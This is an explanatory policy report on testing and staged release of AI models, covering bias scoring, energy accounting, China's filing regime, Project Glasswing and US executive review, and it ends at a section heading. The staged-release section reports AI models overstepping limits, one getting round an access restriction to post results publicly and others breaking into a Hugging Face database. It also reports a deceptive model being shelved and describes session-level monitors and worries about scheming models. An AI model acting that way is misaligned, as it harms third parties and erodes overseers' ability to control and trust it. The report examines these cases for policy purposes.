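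The Bias Benchmark for QA, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University published in 2022, is one of the most widely used bias tests. It consists of short passages followed by multiple-choice questions. A passage in this style might describe a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old waiting for a bus, followed by a question about which of them was forgetful. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In a matching version, the 25-year-old has left her keys at home, and testers see whether the model still picks the older person.

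For the unclear passages, testers count how often the model guesses and how often its guesses match the stereotype:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped guesses ÷ all guesses − 1).

A score of 0 means no lean toward or against the stereotype, and 1 means the model always guesses and always picks the stereotype. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 unclear questions right by declining to guess, and 80 of its 100 guesses match the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.06. A second model guesses every time, and 530 of its 1,000 guesses match the stereotype. Its score is 1 × (1.06 − 1) = 0.06 as well.

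One of the two models rarely guesses but is strongly biased when it does, while the other guesses constantly with a slight bias. Both would fail under a legal maximum score of 0.05, and both would pass under a maximum of 0.07. A model that guessed every time and split its guesses evenly would score a perfect 0 without giving a single right answer. Testers can see these differences if they look at accuracy and bias separately, but not from a pass mark on the combined score.

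Averages can also hide a bias against one group. If a model favours stereotypes about older people and rejects stereotypes about women to the same degree, its average score may be close to zero. A regulator would therefore need a separate score for each group and have to decide which groups to include.

### What benchmark scores are worth

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of benchmarks, or how well they measure what they are meant to measure. They searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, used an AI model to narrow 2,189 candidate papers to 522, and had 29 experts choose and review 445 that introduced a benchmark.

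The reviewers found weaknesses in almost all the papers. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, especially in benchmarks for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, and just over half presented evidence that their benchmark was valid.

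These figures describe research papers from 2018 to 2024 on subjects from mathematics to law, and only a minority concerned bias or safety. They show how researchers design and report tests, but not how often a score is wrong. The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. Still, the weaknesses matter more in a law than in research, because a researcher who doubts a benchmark can use another one. A company that fails a legal benchmark can't sell its product, and will want a court to examine the definition, the choice of questions and the margin of error.

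Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define precisely what they are measuring, measure its parts separately, choose questions that represent the whole range of cases, and vary the wording, because models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. A regulator that followed all of this advice would solve the technical problems but not the disagreement about what counts as harm, which is why so many of the definitions were contested.

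### Social effects

Before release, testers can check for social harms that arise in conversation, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a user who mentions suicide or revealing private information about a named person. These tests are similar to the safeguard tests that evaluators already run.

Wider effects are much harder to test. The Sanders bill would also require laws that prevent job losses from AI and share its gains with the public. But testing a model can't show how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers do with it, what it costs and what competing models can do. If a regulator asked for a forecast, the developer would choose favourable assumptions, and officials wouldn't know for years whether the forecast was right. Blocking one model would also save few jobs if a similar one was already on sale. Governments can use tax, training and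 unemployment insurance to respond to job losses as they happen, without predicting which model will cause them.

### Energy and water

Energy use looks easier to regulate, since it has a physical unit. A model's total energy use is

energy for training + (energy per query × number of queries),

and the same formula works for water and carbon emissions. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The French developer Mistral reported a month earlier that a 400-token reply from its assistant, about a page of text, used 45 millilitres of water and emitted 1.14 grams.

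Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's and its water figure is about 170 times as large, but the companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Google measured the median prompt, counted the clean electricity it buys and included only the water its data centres use. Mistral measured a reply of fixed length and used a life-cycle method, which includes effects outside the data centre. Regulators would have to settle all of these choices before setting a legal limit, and the same model could pass or fail depending on what they chose.

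The number of queries is the bigger problem, because nobody knows it before release. The table assumes a hypothetical 50 gigawatt-hours for training and uses Google's figure for the energy an ordinary query consumes.

| First year of use | Energy for queries | Total | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million queries a day | 9 GWh | 59 GWh | 85% |
| 1 billion queries a day | 88 GWh | 138 GWh | 36% |
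| 1 billion a day, each using ten times the energy | 876 GWh | 926 GWh | 5% |

A limit on total energy use would penalize developers of popular models, while a limit on energy per query would leave those models' total use uncapped. A per-query limit would also soon be out of date, since Google said that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. The result would also depend on which queries the testers chose, because long tasks by AI agents use far more energy than a single text reply.

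A check at release also comes too late to limit the energy used in training, and refusing approval would waste the energy already used. Officials who wanted to limit it would have to act before training began, or when the company applied to build the data centre. Effects on water supplies and electricity bills depend on where the data centre is, so local officials are better placed to judge them than the reviewer of a model. Some already do. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 100 local communities had passed moratoriums on data centres by March 2026.

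Delay is also an expensive way to reduce emissions. Mistral estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes. If each tonne does $100 of damage, the total is about $2 million. A one-month delay to a model that brings its users $20 million of benefits a month would cost ten times as much and prevent only a small part of those emissions. A tax of $100 a tonne would add about a hundredth of a cent to each Mistral reply. That is too little to change most people's habits, but it would make the company pay for the damage and give it a reason to use cleaner electricity.

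Europe instead requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the AI Office on request, under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act. Most developers of freely licensed open models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises the Act for leaving a loophole around the energy used to answer queries, which is often a large part of the total. In the last row of the table, a developer that reported only training energy would leave out 95% of what the model used.

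According to *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), Article 95 of the Act makes it voluntary for developers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to assess and reduce their environmental impact. The paper notes that the EU could add requirements when it revises the Act.

The documentation duty seems to have had little influence on companies that use AI. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) reports interviews with 11 people, ten of whom either didn't know the Act or had taken no specific steps to comply with it. The eleventh kept the Act in mind but hadn't heard of its provisions on carbon emissions. The sample is small, the interviews took place before the duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the duty applies to the developers of those models, not their customers. Still, customers can't use the figures to choose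 a cleaner model if they don't know the figures exist.

### China's filing system

Since 2023, China has run a release check based on the content of a model's answers. It applies to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means nearly all chatbots and image generators open to the public.

A company in China that has built a chatbot on its own model usually starts with an algorithm filing, an older procedure in which it describes how the system works. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers, calls this filing largely a formality in the 2024 article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company then needs a separate filing for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the two together a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

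For the generative AI filing, the company assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can launch the service and must display its filing number. It must repeat its assessment after important updates.

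The pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting subversion and harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine.

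| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The standard sets the 90% pass mark in its main text and the others in an appendix of reference methods. Human reviewers and software must each find that at least 90% of the answers pass. The company must update its question banks every month. The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. It must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health.

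A model can pass overall despite serious failures. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about age discrimination, and a random sample of half the bank would include about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 badly, along with every question on three other risks of the same size, and still pass with 90%. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would also reach the pass mark on about one sample in six, and a company that drew five samples would have a 60% chance of passing at least once.

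*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains that under the standard's 2024 draft, companies ran the tests themselves or hired an agency of their choice. Almost none hired one, according to people in the industry. The draft didn't require testers to try to trick the model. It was formally only a recommendation, but officials often asked for better results than it required. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase benefits when the rules look demanding, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated official testing.

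Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only have to register, while Matt Sheehan says regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews by Bit Wise support Sheehan on public-facing products, since officials test the service first and can keep it offline. In practice, these products can't launch until officials approve them. One lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may have to keep doing so for a long time.

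MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that China had accepted 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator accepted 133 of these in September and October. These are services, not separate frontier models, and many are probably small. The regulator doesn't publish rejected or abandoned filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

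An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler local registration, and 955 had completed one by the end of October. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a generative AI filing takes three to six months and a local registration two to three. If that is right, a Chinese company launching its own model waits much longer than the 30 days in the American proposals. It can reduce the burden by launching abroad first or by selling to businesses, where the requirements are lighter. The system does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

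Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the regulator had outsourced its testing, but the article doesn't name the agencies that took it on. If the agencies stay anonymous, the public can't check whether they depend on the companies they test.

The system shows that a government can test hundreds of services a year before release, but what it tests for is much easier to check than severe harm, because a reviewer can compare an answer with a list of banned content. The 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons. An earlier technical document had told developers to pay attention to malware, weapons and models that deceive people, but Bit Wise notes that the 2024 draft dropped that reference.

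Companies also concentrate on what is tested. Chinese police inspected filed models and services across the country in 2026, and Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the firms had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The police said most operators had concentrated on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over their data. The state newspaper doesn't explain how the police chose the firms, so the 60% may not be typical. But these firms had problems even though the national standard also has detailed rules on training data.

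### Whose values

China's list of discriminatory content includes regional origin and occupation, which the American bias benchmark doesn't have as categories. The American benchmark includes sexual orientation, which the Chinese list doesn't name. The same model could do well on one and badly on the other. Each list reflects the prejudices its designers thought most important, so neither is a neutral measure of fairness.

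On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements, and the order's main example is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". As an example of the problem, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

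A test could ask an image generator for 100 pictures of a chief executive and count the women. If women ran 10% of large companies, one official might require about 50 women, to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, while another might require about 10, for accuracy. Under the order, a developer that adjusted the model to produce 50 could lose federal business. The same result could therefore pass under one standard and fail under another.

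The order's two principles can also conflict. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order, suggests asking vendors for results from paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best argument for a policy, then for the best argument against it, and compare the answers. If one side's case depends on a factual mistake, a truthful model has to treat the two requests differently, but treating them evenly may require leaving the mistake uncorrected.

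The budget office sets no pass mark. Agencies must request general documents about the model, and can ask for more, such as bias tests and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and has to pay for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. These requirements are milder than an approval rule because a vendor that loses federal contracts can still sell to everyone else. The order also advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market.

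MeriTalk reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed yearly third-party audits of high-risk AI systems to detect discrimination by political affiliation or viewpoint. Progressive groups have long asked for audits of bias against minorities. An auditor could test for both with much the same methods, and a new administration could keep the auditors but change which biases they test for.

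In China, the state chooses the values that models are tested against. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the companies helped write the tests for their own products. In a democracy, a legislature has the best claim to decide, but it would be unwise to let it or an agency write a general test of a model's opinions. Such a test would give whoever was in office influence over what millions of people read, and in the United States it would also face constitutional challenges.

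Existing law is a better source of benchmarks. Legislatures and courts already bar employers from rejecting people because of their race, sex or age, for example. A tester can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. People may still argue about the margin of error, but the rule is already law. This approach works for particular uses such as hiring and lending, but much less well for a general chatbot that answers questions about history.

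### Approval compared with other tools

Requiring companies to publish bias scores and energy figures would take little time, and officials wouldn't have to agree on one definition of fairness. An employer could choose a model with little measured age bias, and a newspaper could choose one that handles political questions evenly. But companies could choose tests that flatter their models, so the law would have to specify the methods and let outsiders repeat some of the measurements.

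Liability works best when someone can identify the victim. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill from Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Edward Markey that would protect people from discrimination by algorithms and let them sue over violations. A court could look at what a system did to a real person instead of predicting it from a benchmark. But an applicant rejected by software may never learn why, so lawsuits would probably depend on published audits for evidence.

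The AI Now Institute's point about information is the best argument for approval, since companies do more research when their sales depend on it. A law could get much of that benefit without giving officials a veto over the results. A developer could release a model as soon as it had published a complete set of bias and energy results, whatever the scores. Officials would check that the results were complete and honestly reported, and buyers would decide how much the scores mattered.

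Each extra condition also makes it more likely that a harmless model fails by chance. If a review has three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, about 14% of harmless models will fail at least one. With ten tests, about 40% will. Testers who spend time on these false failures have less time to test for cyberattack and pathogen risks, where a mistake can be much harder to undo. A developer can usually correct a biased hiring tool after release and pay the people it harmed.

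## How staged release works

Staged release is supposed to limit the damage from failures that the tests missed. This only works if the developer can see what goes wrong at each stage and can withdraw the model. Both get harder as more people gain access.

### From internal use to open weights

A cautious release could pass through six stages, though developers often skip or combine some of them.

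| Stage | What the developer can learn | What could go wrong | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Staff misuse, sabotage of research, attacks on outside systems | Yes, but not what the model has already done |
| Government testers | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Leaks, or a model escaping its test environment | Yes |
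| Selected partners | How useful and reliable the model is in real organisations | Misuse by a partner's employee or someone with a stolen password | Yes, though partners lose a tool |
| Limited public access | Jailbreaks, ordinary users' mistakes | Fraud and bad advice on a small scale | Mostly |
| General access | Rare failures, wider social effects | The same harms on a large scale | Access yes, but other companies may have copied the model's answers |
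| Open weights | What independent researchers find | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these stages for a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not shown. For example, researchers told it to share some results only inside the company, but it got around a restriction on outside access and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged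 everything they missed to be minor. It then restored staff access.

OpenAI could withdraw the model but could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants in a programming contest had already copied the method.

The damage can also be much worse than a leaked result. In July, OpenAI models not available to the public broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing this to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from Apollo Research, warns of a slower danger, that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, to automate AI research or even replace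 safety researchers.

Companies have not always let outsiders test a model before staff start using it widely. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, one company said outsiders finished their safety tests only after broad internal use. Another said outside tests for scheming, hacking and awareness of being tested came before such use, but described its overall practice as "partial".

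### GPT-2 and the first staged releases

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download the model released at each stage, so OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of the releases.

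Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums for signs of misuse and gave four universities and research centres access to study the model. It found people talking about misuse, but hardly any plans and no working tools. Researchers at Cornell found that each increase in size added less to how convincing readers found the text, which gave some reason to expect the largest version would not be much more dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues couldn't rule out secret work by governments or skilled criminals. By the time OpenAI published the largest version, a group of students had already released a similar model, so holding it back would have protected very little.

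Irene Solaiman, the report's lead author, later joined Hugging Face and described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual release, use through a website, use through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Hosting a model lets its developer monitor how people use it, but only while the weights stay private. Stability AI first offered its Stable Diffusion image generator only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

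Closed stages have drawbacks too. Solaiman points out that they concentrate power in large companies, which decide who can use a model, and give outsiders less chance to study it. These problems became much more pressing in 2026, when a company had a model that could find serious flaws in almost everyone's software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and offered it to selected partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page document about the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling to the public. Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. OpenAI also restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 that year.

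The programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before criminals had similar tools. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says over 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

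Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects suggests that the partners' total may be too high. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. If the partners' total relied on the model's ratings in the same way, the true number might be nearer 6,000 than 10,000.

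Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some were so busy that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Most of the usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it remained, so the share was likely to rise. But if a rule had ended the partner stage after 30 days, the model would have become public while most of these flaws were still open to attack.

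On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

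Anthropic drew criticism from the start for choosing its partners alone and leaving out most of Europe. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency still couldn't test the model, although Britain's AI Security Institute could. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico it was deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, said it was the only Europe-based organisation with access at the time.

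Government involvement made the choice of partners more political. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, citing Bloomberg, reported that White House officials had rejected Anthropic's plan to add several dozen organisations on security grounds, while the European Commission was lobbying for access. The June expansion did include organisations in France, Germany, Italy and other European countries. Anthropic also invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic allarga l’accesso a Mythos anche all'Europa (e l’Italia)*.

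A few weeks later, an American export order shut down other versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the preview while ENISA lost it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5, the preview's successor, for some American organisations after the government approved. Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small group of vetted organisations.

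### What a small group can reveal

A group of this size can uncover quite rare failures. Suppose a harm arises once in a million sessions, and 200 organisations each have 50 users who run 20 sessions a day. That makes 200,000 sessions a day and 2.8 million in 14 days. The chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,800,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2.8) ≈ 94%.

The result is sensitive to the size of the group and to how well the developer monitors it.

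| Situation over 14 days | Chance that the developer sees at least one case |
|---|---|
| 200 organisations, developer notices every case | 94% |
| 50 organisations, developer notices every case | 50% |
| 200 organisations, developer notices one case in five | 43% |
| 200 organisations, only a tenth of their sessions could trigger the harm | 24% |

A developer that saw no cases in 14 days would still have weak evidence about how often they would occur in public use. By the 3/*n* rule, a rate of about one in a million would remain plausible after 2.8 million sessions without a case. If the public then ran 100 million sessions a day, about 100 cases would occur daily at that rate.

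The calculation also assumes that partners use the model as the public would, which is unlikely. A security engineer at Cisco who scans code for flaws doesn't ask the model for medical advice during a crisis, and probably doesn't use it to steal from strangers' bank accounts. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would use the model to break into other people's computers. A random group of 10,000 people would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person, but 10,000 employees of vetted companies might include none. In that case, extending the partner stage from two weeks to two years wouldn't reveal this misuse. If 100 million people then gained access, about 10,000 of them would use the model to break into computers.

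Partners are more useful for finding harms that come from the model itself. If a model tends to exceed its instructions during long tasks, it will probably do so for a bank as well as for a teenager. Real use can also show where test results are misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave.

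Developers can fill some of the gap by hiring people to act as criminals, but hired attackers share the assumptions of whoever hires them. A limited public stage would be better if the developer picked people at random from a waiting list and capped how much each could do. Anthropic picked partners whose software most needed protection, which was sensible for its purpose, but it learned little about how the public would behave.

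*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Stanford researchers, recommends that outsiders audit a model during its staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. A board could also reserve places for schools, small businesses and people who speak less common languages. The dispute over Mythos suggests that such a board would need protection from political pressure as well as from the developer.

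### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI already moves its own models through three stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In the research stage, models stay in isolated test environments. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, they are released to customers. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

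While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave. Once employees start using the model, it can reach more of the internet and of the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on how well it has trained the model to behave and on live monitoring for attempts to get around security or send data to unauthorised places.

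OpenAI stopped one model at the last of these reviews. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in keeping to its authorised tasks and in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

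That decision presumably cost OpenAI some sales, so the reviews have some force. But OpenAI sets the standard, judges whether a model meets it and can change it. Its November post says an internal safety advisory group "may" review decisions and a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee them, but the post gives no outside body a vote. A company under more pressure from a rival could approve the same model under the same process.

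### What a law would have to add

A legal version of staged release would need written conditions for each step that someone outside the company could check. Anthropic said it would release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had "highly robust safeguards", but it didn't define them. A statute or regulator could require that outside experts fail to find a general jailbreak in 100 hours, and that partners run 3 million monitored sessions without a severe harm. For a model that is good at hacking, it could also require that maintainers fix 80% of the serious flaws reported to them. Mythos Preview would have had to wait, because the figure for open-source projects was 14% in May. To keep slow maintainers from blocking a release forever, the rule could instead accept a 90-day wait after the last report.

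Release conditions could apply before a developer uses a model internally. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that staff should not use a new version of a covered model, except to test its safety, until ten days after the developer files a digital fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. The fingerprint would stop a company from testing one version and using another. The wait could rise to 90 days as dangerous behaviour takes longer to appear, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The rule would be easy to enforce because anyone can check whether the wait has passed, but it sets no standard for the test results.

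OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, rather than wait a fixed period, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of earlier misconduct. A law could require both a minimum wait and a written safety argument at the end of it.

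The law would also need to require developers to monitor each stage and report what they find. With 200,000 sessions a day, a monitor that flagged 1% would produce 2,000 alerts. If each took a person ten minutes to check, the developer would need about 42 full-time reviewers. At 100 million sessions a day, the same method would need more than 20,000, so the developer would have to rely mainly on automated monitors and review a sample by hand. Some customers would object to the developer reading their sessions. A hospital could accept automated checks, with human review of only the serious alerts, but a law that let customers opt out of all monitoring would also let criminals opt out.

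The reports should cover near misses as well as deaths and large losses. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident would leave out most of what OpenAI learned from its long-running model, because nobody was hurt. A regulator that heard only about disasters would learn about a failure too late for staged release to help.

Finally, someone would need the power to move a model back to an earlier stage. The developer can already do this for a hosted model, often faster than any official could, so a legal power would matter when the developer refused. It would work best if the conditions for each stage continued to apply after release, so that a new general jailbreak would automatically restrict the model to selected partners until the developer fixed it. This would disrupt businesses that had built the model into their products, so the rule could let them keep using it for low-risk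 tasks or switch to the previous model. The conditions for publishing the weights should be the strictest, since published weights can't be recalled.

### Comparison with clinical trials

The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that laboratories should keep developing AI freely and delay only its wide release, as with new medicines. American drug trials are an example of a compulsory staged process. Phase 1 usually tests the drug in 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 in roughly 300 to 3,000, usually with a comparison group. The company needs approval before it can sell the drug, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards.

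Drug law has the three elements that AI company practice lacks. A company must file its trial plan before giving the drug to anyone and report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the Food and Drug Administration can halt a trial or withdraw a drug. Because the company has to state in the plan what the trial will measure, it can't easily choose a flattering measure once the results are in.

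The analogy with drug trials is weakest on who faces the danger, since Hugging Face, unlike a trial patient, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. This seriously weakens the Observer's view that development can continue as before, because an unreleased model, unlike an unreleased drug, can break into another company's database. Phase 3 patients also resemble the people who will eventually take the drug, but Glasswing's partners did not resemble the model's eventual users. And while a drug stays the same from one phase to the next, a developer may retrain its model between stages, which makes the earlier results less reliable.

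Phase 3 drug trials can miss rare harms too. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people, which is why monitoring continues after approval. AI developers can collect far more data in far less time, since one user may run hundreds of sessions in two weeks. However, repeated sessions by the same person reveal less than sessions by different people.

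Drug trials often take years, by which time an AI model could be obsolete. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. A law could give government testers 30 days from the start of internal use, followed by two weeks of access for selected partners and two weeks of limited public access. These stages would take 58 days, nearly a third of a six-month lead. This delay is easier to justify for a model that is much more capable than those already available to the public than for a minor update, which could go straight to general access.

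## Review by executive order and voluntary accord in the United States, 2026

In June 2026, the United States tried something close to mandatory testing and staged release without passing a law. Federal officials previewed OpenAI's newest model and approved its first customers individually, and the public got access about two weeks later. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale. President Trump had just signed an executive order inviting companies to submit models voluntarily, but agencies hadn't yet written the procedure for doing so.

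### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other people in the technology industry, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Under the leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, companies could have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before wider release. Trump signed a version with 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

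Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns defence against hackers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the signed text, directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to find and fix software flaws. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get the strongest models, where appropriate, to protect themselves.

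The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer whose model crossed the NSA's classified threshold could give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

The government can test a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with partners. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, testing can last until 31 March, and two weeks of partner use would then delay public release until 14 April. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the total wait could be much longer than 30 days.

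The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it does not ban it either, because it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. It also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if a 30-day review took 45 days. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

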